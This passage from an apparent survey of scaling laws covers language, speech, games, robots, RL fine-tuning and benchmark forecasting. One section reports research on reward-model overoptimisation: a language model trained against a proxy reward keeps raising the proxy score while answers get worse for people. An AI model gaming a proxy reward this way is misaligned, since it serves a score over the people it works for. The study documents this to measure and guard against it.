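The last layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% in the larger networks and about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate from zero over the first 1.57 billion tokens of every run. For a small network, this warm-up can be longer than the best length for the whole run. DeepMind suggested lowering the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run, but doing so moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final match used a constant rate.

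All three faults hurt small networks most, so they changed the slope of the line. An error of equal proportion at every size would not have changed it. In the original set-up, the best number of tokens per weight fell from about 1,500 at the smallest compute budget to 8 at the largest, but after the corrections it stayed between 14 and 16.

DeepMind's third method also had a fault. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the company's runs from the positions and colours of points on a published graph and refitted the formula. The data exponent rose from 0.285 to 0.366 and the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000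 training runs. It also weakens Liu and Gore's case for a universal exponent of 1/3, since they cite both the faulty and the corrected data exponents as support.

The corrected exponents also explain why developers can use a simple rule of thumb. In the formula, the best ratio of tokens to weights changes with compute as

D/N ∝ C^((α−β)/(α+β))

so it hardly changes if α and β are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. The new fit gives α = 0.348 and β = 0.366 and a best ratio of around 20, which is the ratio DeepMind actually used for Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70.

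Yet the two sets of constants predict nearly the same loss. For a network with Chinchilla's size and data, the original constants give 1.92 nats and the corrected ones 1.97, a difference of under 3%, although the optimal ratios they imply differ by a factor of 3.5. Near the optimum, loss changes little with model size, so many splits of a budget give almost the same loss. This makes the loss fairly easy to predict even though the best split is hard to locate.

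### Speech

Speech researchers have measured both the loss in predicting sound and the errors in finished transcripts. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol at Amazon measured the loss of networks trained to predict the next tenth of a second of a recording from what came before. A single formula matched the losses of 21 transformers with 2 to 11 layers, trained on 134 to 23,000 hours of spoken commands.

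The reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the transformers improved faster. Hestness and colleagues had found that architecture does not affect the exponent, though they varied data rather than compute. Both designs approached the same floor, which Droppo and Elibol take as a sign that the floor depends on the recordings and not on the network.

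Their exponents for size and data are 0.016 and 0.019, about a tenth of the compute exponents. The gap is mostly because the size and data exponents describe the whole loss, not just the part above the floor.

In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained 13 models to transcribe and translate speech. The models had 250 million to 18 billion weights and were trained on up to 360,000 hours of recordings in 150 languages. The researchers measured transcription accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. On six sets of English recordings, the average rate fell from 12.1% to 6.3% as the models grew from 250 million to 9 billion weights. In the 50 languages with the least training data, it fell from 59% to 45% as the models grew from 1 billion to 9 billion weights.

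Chen and colleagues fitted a power law in model size for each language and found that it explained about 95% of the variation. They conclude that final performance is reliably predictable, but a close fit to seven model sizes is weaker evidence of this than a correct forecast for an eighth would be. Their law also has no lower limit on the error rate, and the English results suggest that it needs one. From 250 million to 2 billion weights, the average error rate fell with an exponent of about 0.26, but from 2 billion to 9 billion the exponent was only about 0.08. On a standard set of clear English recordings, the 18-billion-weight model had an error rate of 2.0%, against 1.9% for the 9-billion one. Extending the early trend would therefore have overestimated the improvement from larger models.

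Larger networks may also do no better than small ones when training data is scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models*, Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that choose among candidate transcripts produced by another system. When they trained these networks from scratch, versions with 5 million and 700 million weights did equally well, because the shortage of transcribed speech limited them all. When the networks were first trained on a large body of text, the larger ones did better.

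### Comparing the exponents

| Domain | Source | Measure of error | Quantity varied | Exponent | Floor subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Hestness and colleagues | Log loss per word | Data | 0.066 | No |
| Text | Kaplan and colleagues | Log loss per token | Data | 0.095 | No |
| Text | Besiroglu and colleagues | Log loss per token | Data | 0.37 | Yes |
| Translation | Hestness and colleagues | Share of tokens wrong | Data | 0.13 | No |
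| Image labels | Hestness and colleagues | Share of labels wrong | Data | 0.31 | No |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | Henighan and colleagues | Log loss per colour value | Compute | 0.10 | Yes |
| Video | Henighan and colleagues | Log loss per video token | Compute | 0.14 | Yes |
| Transcription | Hestness and colleagues | Share of characters wrong | Data | 0.30 | No |
| Predicting sound | Droppo and Elibol | Distance from the true sound | Compute | 0.20 | Yes |

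The curve has the same shape in each domain, but these numbers don't show that speech is easier to learn than text. The rows differ in what counts as an error, what the researchers varied and whether they subtracted a floor. The choice of measure can change the exponent even for the same networks and photographs. For the image networks of Hestness and colleagues, the exponent was 0.31 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.49 when the correct label could be anywhere in its top five. Ten times the data would remove 51% of the errors by the first measure and 67% by the second.

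### Forecasting a large run

The best-known forecast of a large model's loss is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which was accurate although it was based on runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If the exponent was about 0.12, as the published graph suggests, the reducible loss fell by two thirds over that range, so predicting the same loss as the largest small model's would have been badly wrong. But the forecast covered one number for one model, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise or tell how much of the success came from careful tuning of the small models.

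Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), at Meta and New York University, suggest in *Small-Scale Experiments* that tuning matters a great deal. They suspected that poor tuning had led many researchers to conclude that scaling laws are unreliable in models with fewer than about 100 million weights. They trained transformers of seven sizes, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the four smallest (4, 8, 17 and 34 million weights), and kept the largest (268 million) for the final test. At each of the four smallest sizes, they tried more than 800 random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

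They then tried to fit the law using only part of this search. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared clearly but extrapolated poorly. With 256, it predicted the larger models accurately. Researchers usually try only a small grid of settings, so many could have missed a scaling law.

Small models need the longer search because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of including such a combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. A short search leaves the smallest models with losses that are too high by varying amounts, and this noise hides the line.

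The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly as a quadratic in some number of directions, γ, which Lourie and colleagues call the effective number of hyperparameters. Settings within ε of the best loss fill a region whose width in each of those directions is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(γ/2). Out of M random tries, the best one typically lands in a region with about 1/M of the total volume. The remaining error after the search therefore shrinks as

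ε ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Trying four times as many combinations halves the error if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. In the experiments, γ fell as the models grew, eventually to 1, so a modest search is enough for a large model.

Other parts of the method mattered less, though some still had large effects. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%, and choosing separate settings for each length of training cut it by half. Different ways of counting weights made little difference. Porian and colleagues had found that the way of counting changed their exponent considerably, but they were estimating the best way to split a compute budget. Loss changes little near the best split, so small errors can shift the estimate a long way.

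### Limits of extrapolation

The 268-million-weight test model is 8 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and takes about 64 times the compute to train if data grows in proportion. The forecast was still accurate at that size. To see what happens at larger sizes, Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. Small models have losses so far above the irreducible loss that they provide little information about its value.

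The assumption made about the floor can change which design a researcher would choose. Lourie and colleagues compared "pre-norm" transformers, which apply normalisation before each block of computation, with "post-norm" transformers, which apply it after. Normalisation keeps the signals between layers at a steady scale. Pre-norm did better at the sizes tested. When the researchers let each version have its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both assumptions predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the measurements which was right. They favour pre-norm because it was also much easier to tune, and they advise against choosing a design by extrapolated loss alone.

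OpenAI's forecast covered a compute gap more than 150 times wider than their test did. The two results are compatible if OpenAI's small models were large enough for the loss curve to have started levelling off towards its lower limit, but OpenAI has not published enough to check this.

### Changing the recipe or the data

All these experiments measure average loss under a fixed recipe, and the curves can change when the recipe does. In *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a speech recogniser by connecting a speech network to a language model through a small linking network. They trained the same parts in several ways on 2,000 to 10,000 hours of Chinese speech. When they trained only the linking network, the character error rate fell from 20.9% to 17.8% as data increased. When they trained the parts in stages and finished by training everything together,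 it fell from 15.8% to 10.4%. These results imply scaling exponents of about 0.10 and 0.26 with respect to compute. A third method, which trained the speech network first, reached an error rate of 8.2% with half the compute of the second, and a curve fitted to the first method would not have predicted the results of the other two.

The data matters just as much. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on increasing amounts of speech from one mix of sources, and its error rates in Korean, Polish and Dutch stopped improving between about 22,000 and 180,000 hours. Those error rates dropped sharply when the next 180,000 hours came from a different collection, although a forecaster would reasonably have expected little from doubling the data again. More weights could not make up for missing data either. With only one hour of examples for translating Japanese speech into English,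 models of every size did it poorly.

The pattern was more orderly when Kaplan and colleagues changed only the test text. Their models' losses were higher on books and Wikipedia than on held-out web pages, but by a roughly constant amount, so the losses fell together as the models grew. Average loss on a new kind of text is therefore partly predictable, at least when the text is this similar to the training data.

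Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to comparing models trained on the same data, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but be good at different things. When the data is the same, they argue, models with equal loss have similar abilities, so a researcher can use loss to choose between designs without knowing what those abilities will be.

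## Scaling experiments on reward in games and control

Scaling laws for loss depend on test data that stay the same while the network improves, and on a loss that reflects every small improvement. Neither condition holds in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent, meaning a network that chooses actions, to collect more reward. Researchers have successfully extrapolated some curves for agents, but mostly after changing what they measured.

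### Two obstacles

An agent learns from the results of its own actions, so its training data change as it improves. In a video game, it meets only the first few enemies until it can survive long enough to reach later parts of the game, where it has to learn new things. The data for a language model trained on a fixed collection of text do not change in this way.

Reward also may not rise smoothly as an agent improves. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The designer's choice of points therefore makes a graph of the mean return (the average total reward per play) uneven even if the agent's skill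 grows steadily.

### Elo scores in board games

In a two-player game, wins and losses give a better scale. The Elo system assigns ratings so that the gap Δ between two players determines how often the stronger one should win:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A gap of 100 Elo points means the stronger player wins 64% of the time, and a gap of 400 means 91%. A player's rating equals 400·log₁₀(γ), where γ is the player's strength, and the odds of beating an opponent are the ratio of the two players' strengths. If Elo rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute, strength is therefore proportional to a power of compute, with an exponent equal to that number divided by 400.

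Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found such a line in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, guided by a search through possible moves. On every board from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, the best Elo for a given amount of compute stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Each added row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

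Jones then fitted the curves to small boards only and predicted the curves for larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as the fit included more small boards. This extrapolation differs from those in language and vision because the problem grows as well as the network. It worked for a game with very simple rules in which only the board size changes, and Jones cautions that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex.

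Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that AlphaZero's Elo also rose linearly with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but with a much lower slope than in Hex. Strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute should win 59% of the time, compared with about 70% in Hex. They could not say whether the games or the network designs caused the difference. The network's loss on positions labelled by a program that solves the game predicted the scaling of playing strength poorly.

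Both studies show that such a line must end at perfect play, which no agent can exceed. Elo ratings also describe results against a particular pool of opponents, so an agent with a very high rating can still lose to an opponent unlike any in the pool, as happened to strong Go programs.

### Larger agents that played worse

Scaling trends can also break down well before agents reach perfect play. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained agents on Checkers and on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Elo rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. A second set of Oware agents with different hyperparameters scored higher, so the first set had not reached perfect play.

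The proposed cause is how often late positions repeat in these games. In Connect Four, players add pieces, so the number of possible positions keeps growing and any particular late position is rare. In Checkers and Oware, players remove pieces until few are left, so the same nearly empty boards recur often. These late positions matter little, because a simple search can find the right move, but they make up a large share of the common positions in training. The larger Oware networks predicted the outcomes of these positions better than the small ones did, but predicted early positions worse.

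The largest Oware network's loss on early positions fell, levelled off, and then rose towards the end of training, which means the network learned these positions and then forgot them. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the correct value of an early position keeps shifting as the agent's play changes, while a nearly finished game has a settled outcome. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Removing the late turns from the training data did not fix the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in Checkers. Among the small networks, performance rose smoothly with size, so a forecaster would have seen no sign of the reversal.

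### Compute as the yardstick

Most tasks have no opponent and so no obvious Elo. Hilton and colleagues dealt with this by measuring performance in units of compute. They define an agent's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute that would train a network of any size in the same family to the same return. If the cheapest way to average 15 points in StarPilot takes 10^16 operations, then every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^16, however it was trained. On this scale the uneven learning curves became regular, and a formula much like the one for language models fitted them:

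I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of weights, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula gives the best network size for a compute budget. That size grew as compute to a power between 0.40 and 0.65 in StarPilot and two similar games, and to a power of about 0.76 in a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues regard these exponents as uncertain, partly because they did not tune a separate learning-rate schedule for each budget. The constants multiplying the powers varied far more than the exponents. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on a toy task of labelling handwritten digits.

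By definition, the best agent for any compute budget has an intrinsic performance equal to that budget, so the formula cannot forecast what return an agent will reach with a larger budget. Researchers have to train an agent to a given return to learn how much compute it takes. Hilton and colleagues found more informative measures for two games. In CoinRun, where an agent either reaches a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to intrinsic performance to the power −0.40 on the easy setting and −0.48 on the hard one, so ten times the compute cut the ratio by 60% and 67%, respectively. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo followed a trend line until the agents became strong, then began to fall below it.

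Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, also avoid forecasting return. They studied simulated robots whose networks estimate how much future reward each action will bring, a family of methods with a reputation for erratic behaviour. Such an agent can store its experience and train on it repeatedly. The number of training updates per new piece of experience, σ, therefore sets a trade between data and compute. For a chosen return, the data required follow

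D = D_min + (k/σ)^a

where D_min is an amount of experience that no amount of reuse can replace, and k and a are fitted constants. Compute generally rises as σ rises. A fit to low values of σ predicted the data and compute needed at higher ones, provided that the batch size and learning rate shrank as σ grew. This is useful to a roboticist who has a target in mind and wants to know whether to buy more processors or collect more experience. It leaves open how good the robot could become.

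### Forecasts for StarPilot and Craftax

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to forecast performance itself. They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a harder game of exploration and combat on a series of levels. In both, a program generates a new version of the game for each play, so an agent cannot memorise it. Their main idea was to give single-player agents Elo scores. Each pair of agents plays the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game, and the agent with the higher return on a version wins it. Only the order of the two returns counts, so a 10-point bonus at the end of a level no longer distorts the scale.

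They worked in stages and checked each one:

1. They searched for the best batch size and learning rate at budgets up to 10^16 operations and fitted power laws to them. At 10^17 operations, the predicted settings gave a mean return of 32.0 in StarPilot, against 32.3 for the best settings found, and 63.5 against 64.8 in Craftax.
2. They found the best network size at budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 and extrapolated to 10^18. The prediction was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. Using the predicted size cost only 8 and 25 Elo points.
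3. They fitted a straight line to the best Elo at each budget up to 10^17 operations. The slope was 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. They then compared the line with agents trained on 10 and 100 times the compute.

| Game | Compute, relative to the largest fitted budget | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 times | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.8 |
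| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.4 |
| StarPilot | 100 times | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.3 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.4 |

The last column comes from the Elo formula. At 100 times the compute, the StarPilot forecast was 80.2 Elo points too high. Since 10^(−80.2/400) is 0.63, an agent as good as the forecast would beat the real one on 1/1.63, or 61.3%, of the versions. A perfect forecast would give 50%, so the error is 11.3 percentage points. For comparison, under the forecast, an agent with ten times the compute beats the previous one on about 80% of the versions.

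Straight lines fitted to the mean return did much worse than those fitted to Elo. In StarPilot the line fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs. This is good evidence that Elo is more predictable than return when both are fitted with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Zheng and colleagues did not report whether a curve with a bend or a ceiling would have predicted the return well.

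Both forecasts at 100 times the compute were too high, and the Craftax line seems to have been flattening. Between 10 and 100 times the compute, agents of the recommended size gained 210 Elo in StarPilot, close to the slope of 241. In Craftax they gained 123, just over half the slope of 224. Two games are too few to tell whether the flattening is due to chance, but forecasters should not assume that the error will stay the same size with another tenfold increase in compute.

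The forecasts were still good enough to be useful. The large Craftax run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, although it also used 135 billion frames of play rather than 4 billion. But the Elo line could not have predicted the 54.0%, because Elo is a relative score. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such a score is less informative when the reward itself has a meaning, for example when points stand for money or injuries.

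### One skill displacing another

The smooth line for Craftax also hides a reversal at small compute budgets. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14, and beat it again at 10^15. In language modelling, by contrast, the best network size grows steadily with compute.

Zheng and colleagues trace this to a rule of the game. On most levels, an agent must defeat at least eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level the door is always open, but it is inside a mountain, surrounded by stone. Fighting is easier to learn than reaching the door, so agents learn to fight first. Later they learn that going through the door earns more reward, and they stop fighting, even though fighting would still earn some.

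A network needs more capacity to learn a second skill while keeping the first, which favours a larger network. Here the agent gives up one skill for the other, so the small network can reuse the capacity it already has. It also uses less compute per step, so it sees more of the game for the same total compute. The agents' records are consistent with this explanation. Up to 10^14 operations they improved mainly at fighting and rarely entered the second level, and by 3 × 10^14 they were entering it and avoiding battles. The explanation is still a conjecture, but it could be tested directly by locking the first door, so that agents need both skills, and checking whether the reversal disappears.

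The team connects the pattern to "ray interference", in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They conclude that a single law may not hold across all environments, because the shape of this curve depended on where a designer put a door. Another game might have many such exchanges of skills, at compute budgets no one could predict from smaller runs. In Craftax, the team excluded the run at 10^14 operations from its fits for batch size and learning rate because of the reversal. Anyone who had stopped at 3 × 10^14 operations would have concluded that more compute calls for a smaller network. All the runs used one learning algorithm, and another might behave differently.

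The forgetting in Oware looks similar, but its relation to size is the opposite. In Oware the large networks lost the more valuable knowledge, while in Craftax agents of both sizes lost the less valuable skill. In both games, progress on one part of a task undid progress on another, and a law fitted to a single overall score cannot be used to predict this before it happens.

### Robots

Many robots learn by imitating recordings of successful movements, so their training data stay fixed, but they are still judged by success at a task. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to insert a peg into a hole, stack narrow blocks and roll a ball to a target. At each level of precision, the failure rate fell roughly as a power of the number of demonstrations, and the exponent depended strongly on how much precision was required. With 10 millimetres of clearance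 around the peg, the exponent was 0.72, so ten times as many demonstrations removed 81% of failures. With 4 millimetres, the exponent was 0.19, and the same increase removed only 35%.

From these lines Xu and colleagues derived a second law for the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a fixed success rate at tolerance P:

log N = m/(P − c) + n

The amount of data needed grows very rapidly as P approaches c, the finest tolerance the system can reach. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 millimetres, and training on more direct demonstrations, without hesitant corrections at the edge of the hole, lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. A developer working near the limit therefore has reason to examine the sensors and demonstrations before collecting more data.

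These fits use finished runs, and no larger run was held back to test them. Each point comes from one training run, so chance differences between runs could distort the fitted lines. Some of the data requirements used for the second law are extrapolations from the first. For the rolling ball, the law appeared only when the team used a larger network. With the original network, the number of demonstrations explained only 22% of the variation in the results.

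Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, did hold back larger models for testing. They trained networks with 22 million to 8 billion weights to predict a compressed description of what a robot's cameras will show after a given action. The robot can then plan by using the network to predict the outcomes of possible actions and choosing those whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal picture. The team fitted four formulas to models with up to 2 billion weights, then compared the formulas on the models with 4 and 8 billion.

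A plain power law with a floor gave an average error of 0.0020 on recordings from a real robot and 0.0037 on simulated kitchens. A curved law cut these errors to 0.0006 and 0.0014:

L = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

On logarithmic axes, the reducible error under this law falls more steeply as the number of operations grows. With the constants fitted to the real robot, the local slope goes from about −0.22 at 10^20 operations to −0.43 at 10^22. For the simulated kitchens, the error floor is 0.075 under the plain law and 0.171 under the curved law. The higher floor would mean that the largest models are already close to the best this training data can give.

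The curved law has one more constant than the plain one. An extra constant usually improves a fit more than a forecast, so the curved law's success on held-out models is evidence for it. However, Zholus and colleagues chose among the four formulas by comparing their errors on those same models, so the winner's error may be lower than it would be on new models.

The law also predicts the network's prediction error, not the robot's success. For simple reaching in simulation, success improved steadily with compute. When an obstacle blocked the direct path, the trend almost vanished, and a network with 300 million weights did better than one with a billion. The networks were trained to predict only 2 steps ahead. After the team extended this to 10 steps in the final phase of training and added sharper images, larger networks again did better. In a pushing task, no network succeeded below about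 10^22 operations.

On a real robot arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67% of attempts and lifted them in 50%, but completed a pick-and-place task in 27%. Larger models generally succeeded more often, but nobody fitted a scaling law to these rates and tested it.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and award the reward. Scores of this kind cannot exceed 100%, and Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model them with a curve that levels off:

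R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply R rises. When compute C is much larger than C_mid, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), a power law much like that of a loss approaching its floor.

The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) of training for a model with 8 billion weights, then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours and found that the results closely followed the forecast. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and the forecast remained accurate to 45,000. These extrapolations, by factors of 2 and 2.8, are short compared with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which extrapolated by a factor of at least 10,000. They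 also predict the rest of a run already under way, which is easier than predicting a new run from smaller models.

Some changes to the training recipe, such as how to average the loss over answers, mostly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision, which reduced small mismatches between the programs that generate answers and those that train on them, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A method that does best with little compute can have a lower ceiling, so a developer who compares methods only on short runs may choose the wrong one. Not every recipe is predictable. Some of the designs Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable in longer runs, and their fits excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

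The ceiling applies only to a fixed model and dataset. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model in these experiments overtook the 8-billion-weight model with one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both the levelling curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to early training, then compared them with later results. Forecasts to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics but more variable for programming and planning, and they depended on the mix of training problems. The paper's theory derives both curves only as local approximations, so it gives no reason to expect either to hold over a long range.

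Cheng and colleagues also show that a forecast of one score can mislead about another. In many of their experiments, especially in mathematics, training raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. For example, a model that solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time will almost certainly solve both at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 90% and cuts the second to zero, average success on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems. In other cases both scores rose. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised success in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

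### Optimising an imperfect reward

No program can check whether an essay is helpful, so for such tasks developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, enough of this training leads to answers that get high scores but that people do not rate highly.

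Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that this decline follows a regular curve. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the model's new output probabilities and its original ones. When they picked the answer with the best proxy score out of n, the true reward followed

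R = d(α − β·d)

and when they used reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d(α − β·log d)

In both cases the true reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about the best of 1,400 answers, and choosing from more answers lowers the true reward. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the true reward declined.

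Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, although this extends d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Generalizing from the stand-in to people is harder. The large reward model gives consistent judgements and resembles the proxies in design, while human raters disagree with each other and can be fooled in ways that a network cannot. A developer who wants to know where the peak lies for a real product still has to pay people to judge the answers as training proceeds, because the proxy's own score doesn't show when the peak has passed.

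## Benchmark studies of how falling loss becomes task scores

A developer who correctly forecasts a language model's loss still does not know how well the model will do on a mathematics test. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) mark each answer right or wrong, so scores may not change as smoothly as the loss. Researchers can now forecast many benchmark scores to within a few percentage points if smaller models already do somewhat better than guessing. Scores on tasks that every small model fails are much harder to forecast, and these tasks led to a long debate about whether abilities appear suddenly.

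### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) listed emergent abilities, for which performance stays near chance in small models and rises sharply in larger ones. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, these include multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised programming tasks. Such jumps are hard to forecast because the models below them all score about the same, which leaves no trend to extend.

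Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the scoring rule. Suppose a 20-token answer counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Probability of each right token | Loss per token, in nats | Probability that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
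| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The loss can fall steadily while the score stays at zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. A test with few questions makes the rise look even sharper. A model with p = 0.7 is over 800 times as likely to get an answer right as one with p = 0.5, but on a test of 1,000 questions it would usually get none or one right. If the scoring rule causes the jump, the jump should disappear under a smoother measure, such as the probability of the right answer, and Schaeffer and co-authors showed cases where it does.

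Snell and colleagues found that switching to a continuous measure does not always remove sudden jumps in scores. The jumps remained when they used a measure based on probabilities to score models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. They also point out that in many practical settings the all-or-nothing score is the one people care about. For example, a program with one wrong token may not run, however probable the other tokens were.

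As the arithmetic above shows, a score can jump without any sudden change in the network. But this helps forecasters only if they can convert the smooth measure back into the score, which is surprisingly difficult for multiple-choice questions.

### Probability on the wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how multiple-choice scores are calculated, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The scoring program takes the log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, converts it back into a probability, and divides this by the total probability of all the listed answers. It marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share. The probabilities of the wrong answers affect only the last two steps, the division and the marking.

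If a model puts a probability of 0.4 on the correct answer out of four and spreads the other 0.6 evenly, it gets the question right. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong answer, it gets the question wrong, with exactly the same loss on the correct answer. An invented example shows what this can do as models grow:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
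| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the correct answer, in nats | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

The medium model has learned that two of the answers are plausible, but not yet which of them is correct. Its loss is well below the small model's, but its score on this question is worse.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between each question's score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for the listed answers reduced that share to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, a smooth measure based on the squared errors in the probabilities, did not restore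 them. A continuous measure can still depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which may be why some jumps remain after a change of metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because shifting probability from one wrong answer to another may or may not change whether the model answers a question correctly. However, they measured single questions, and an average over hundreds of questions can rise smoothly even if many individual answers switch between right and wrong. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, but those probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the correct answer. Nobody has shown that such forecasts would be accurate enough.

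### Forecasts from scores above chance

Benchmark averages turn out to be fairly regular once models do better than guessing. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple skip the loss altogether and fit the score Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

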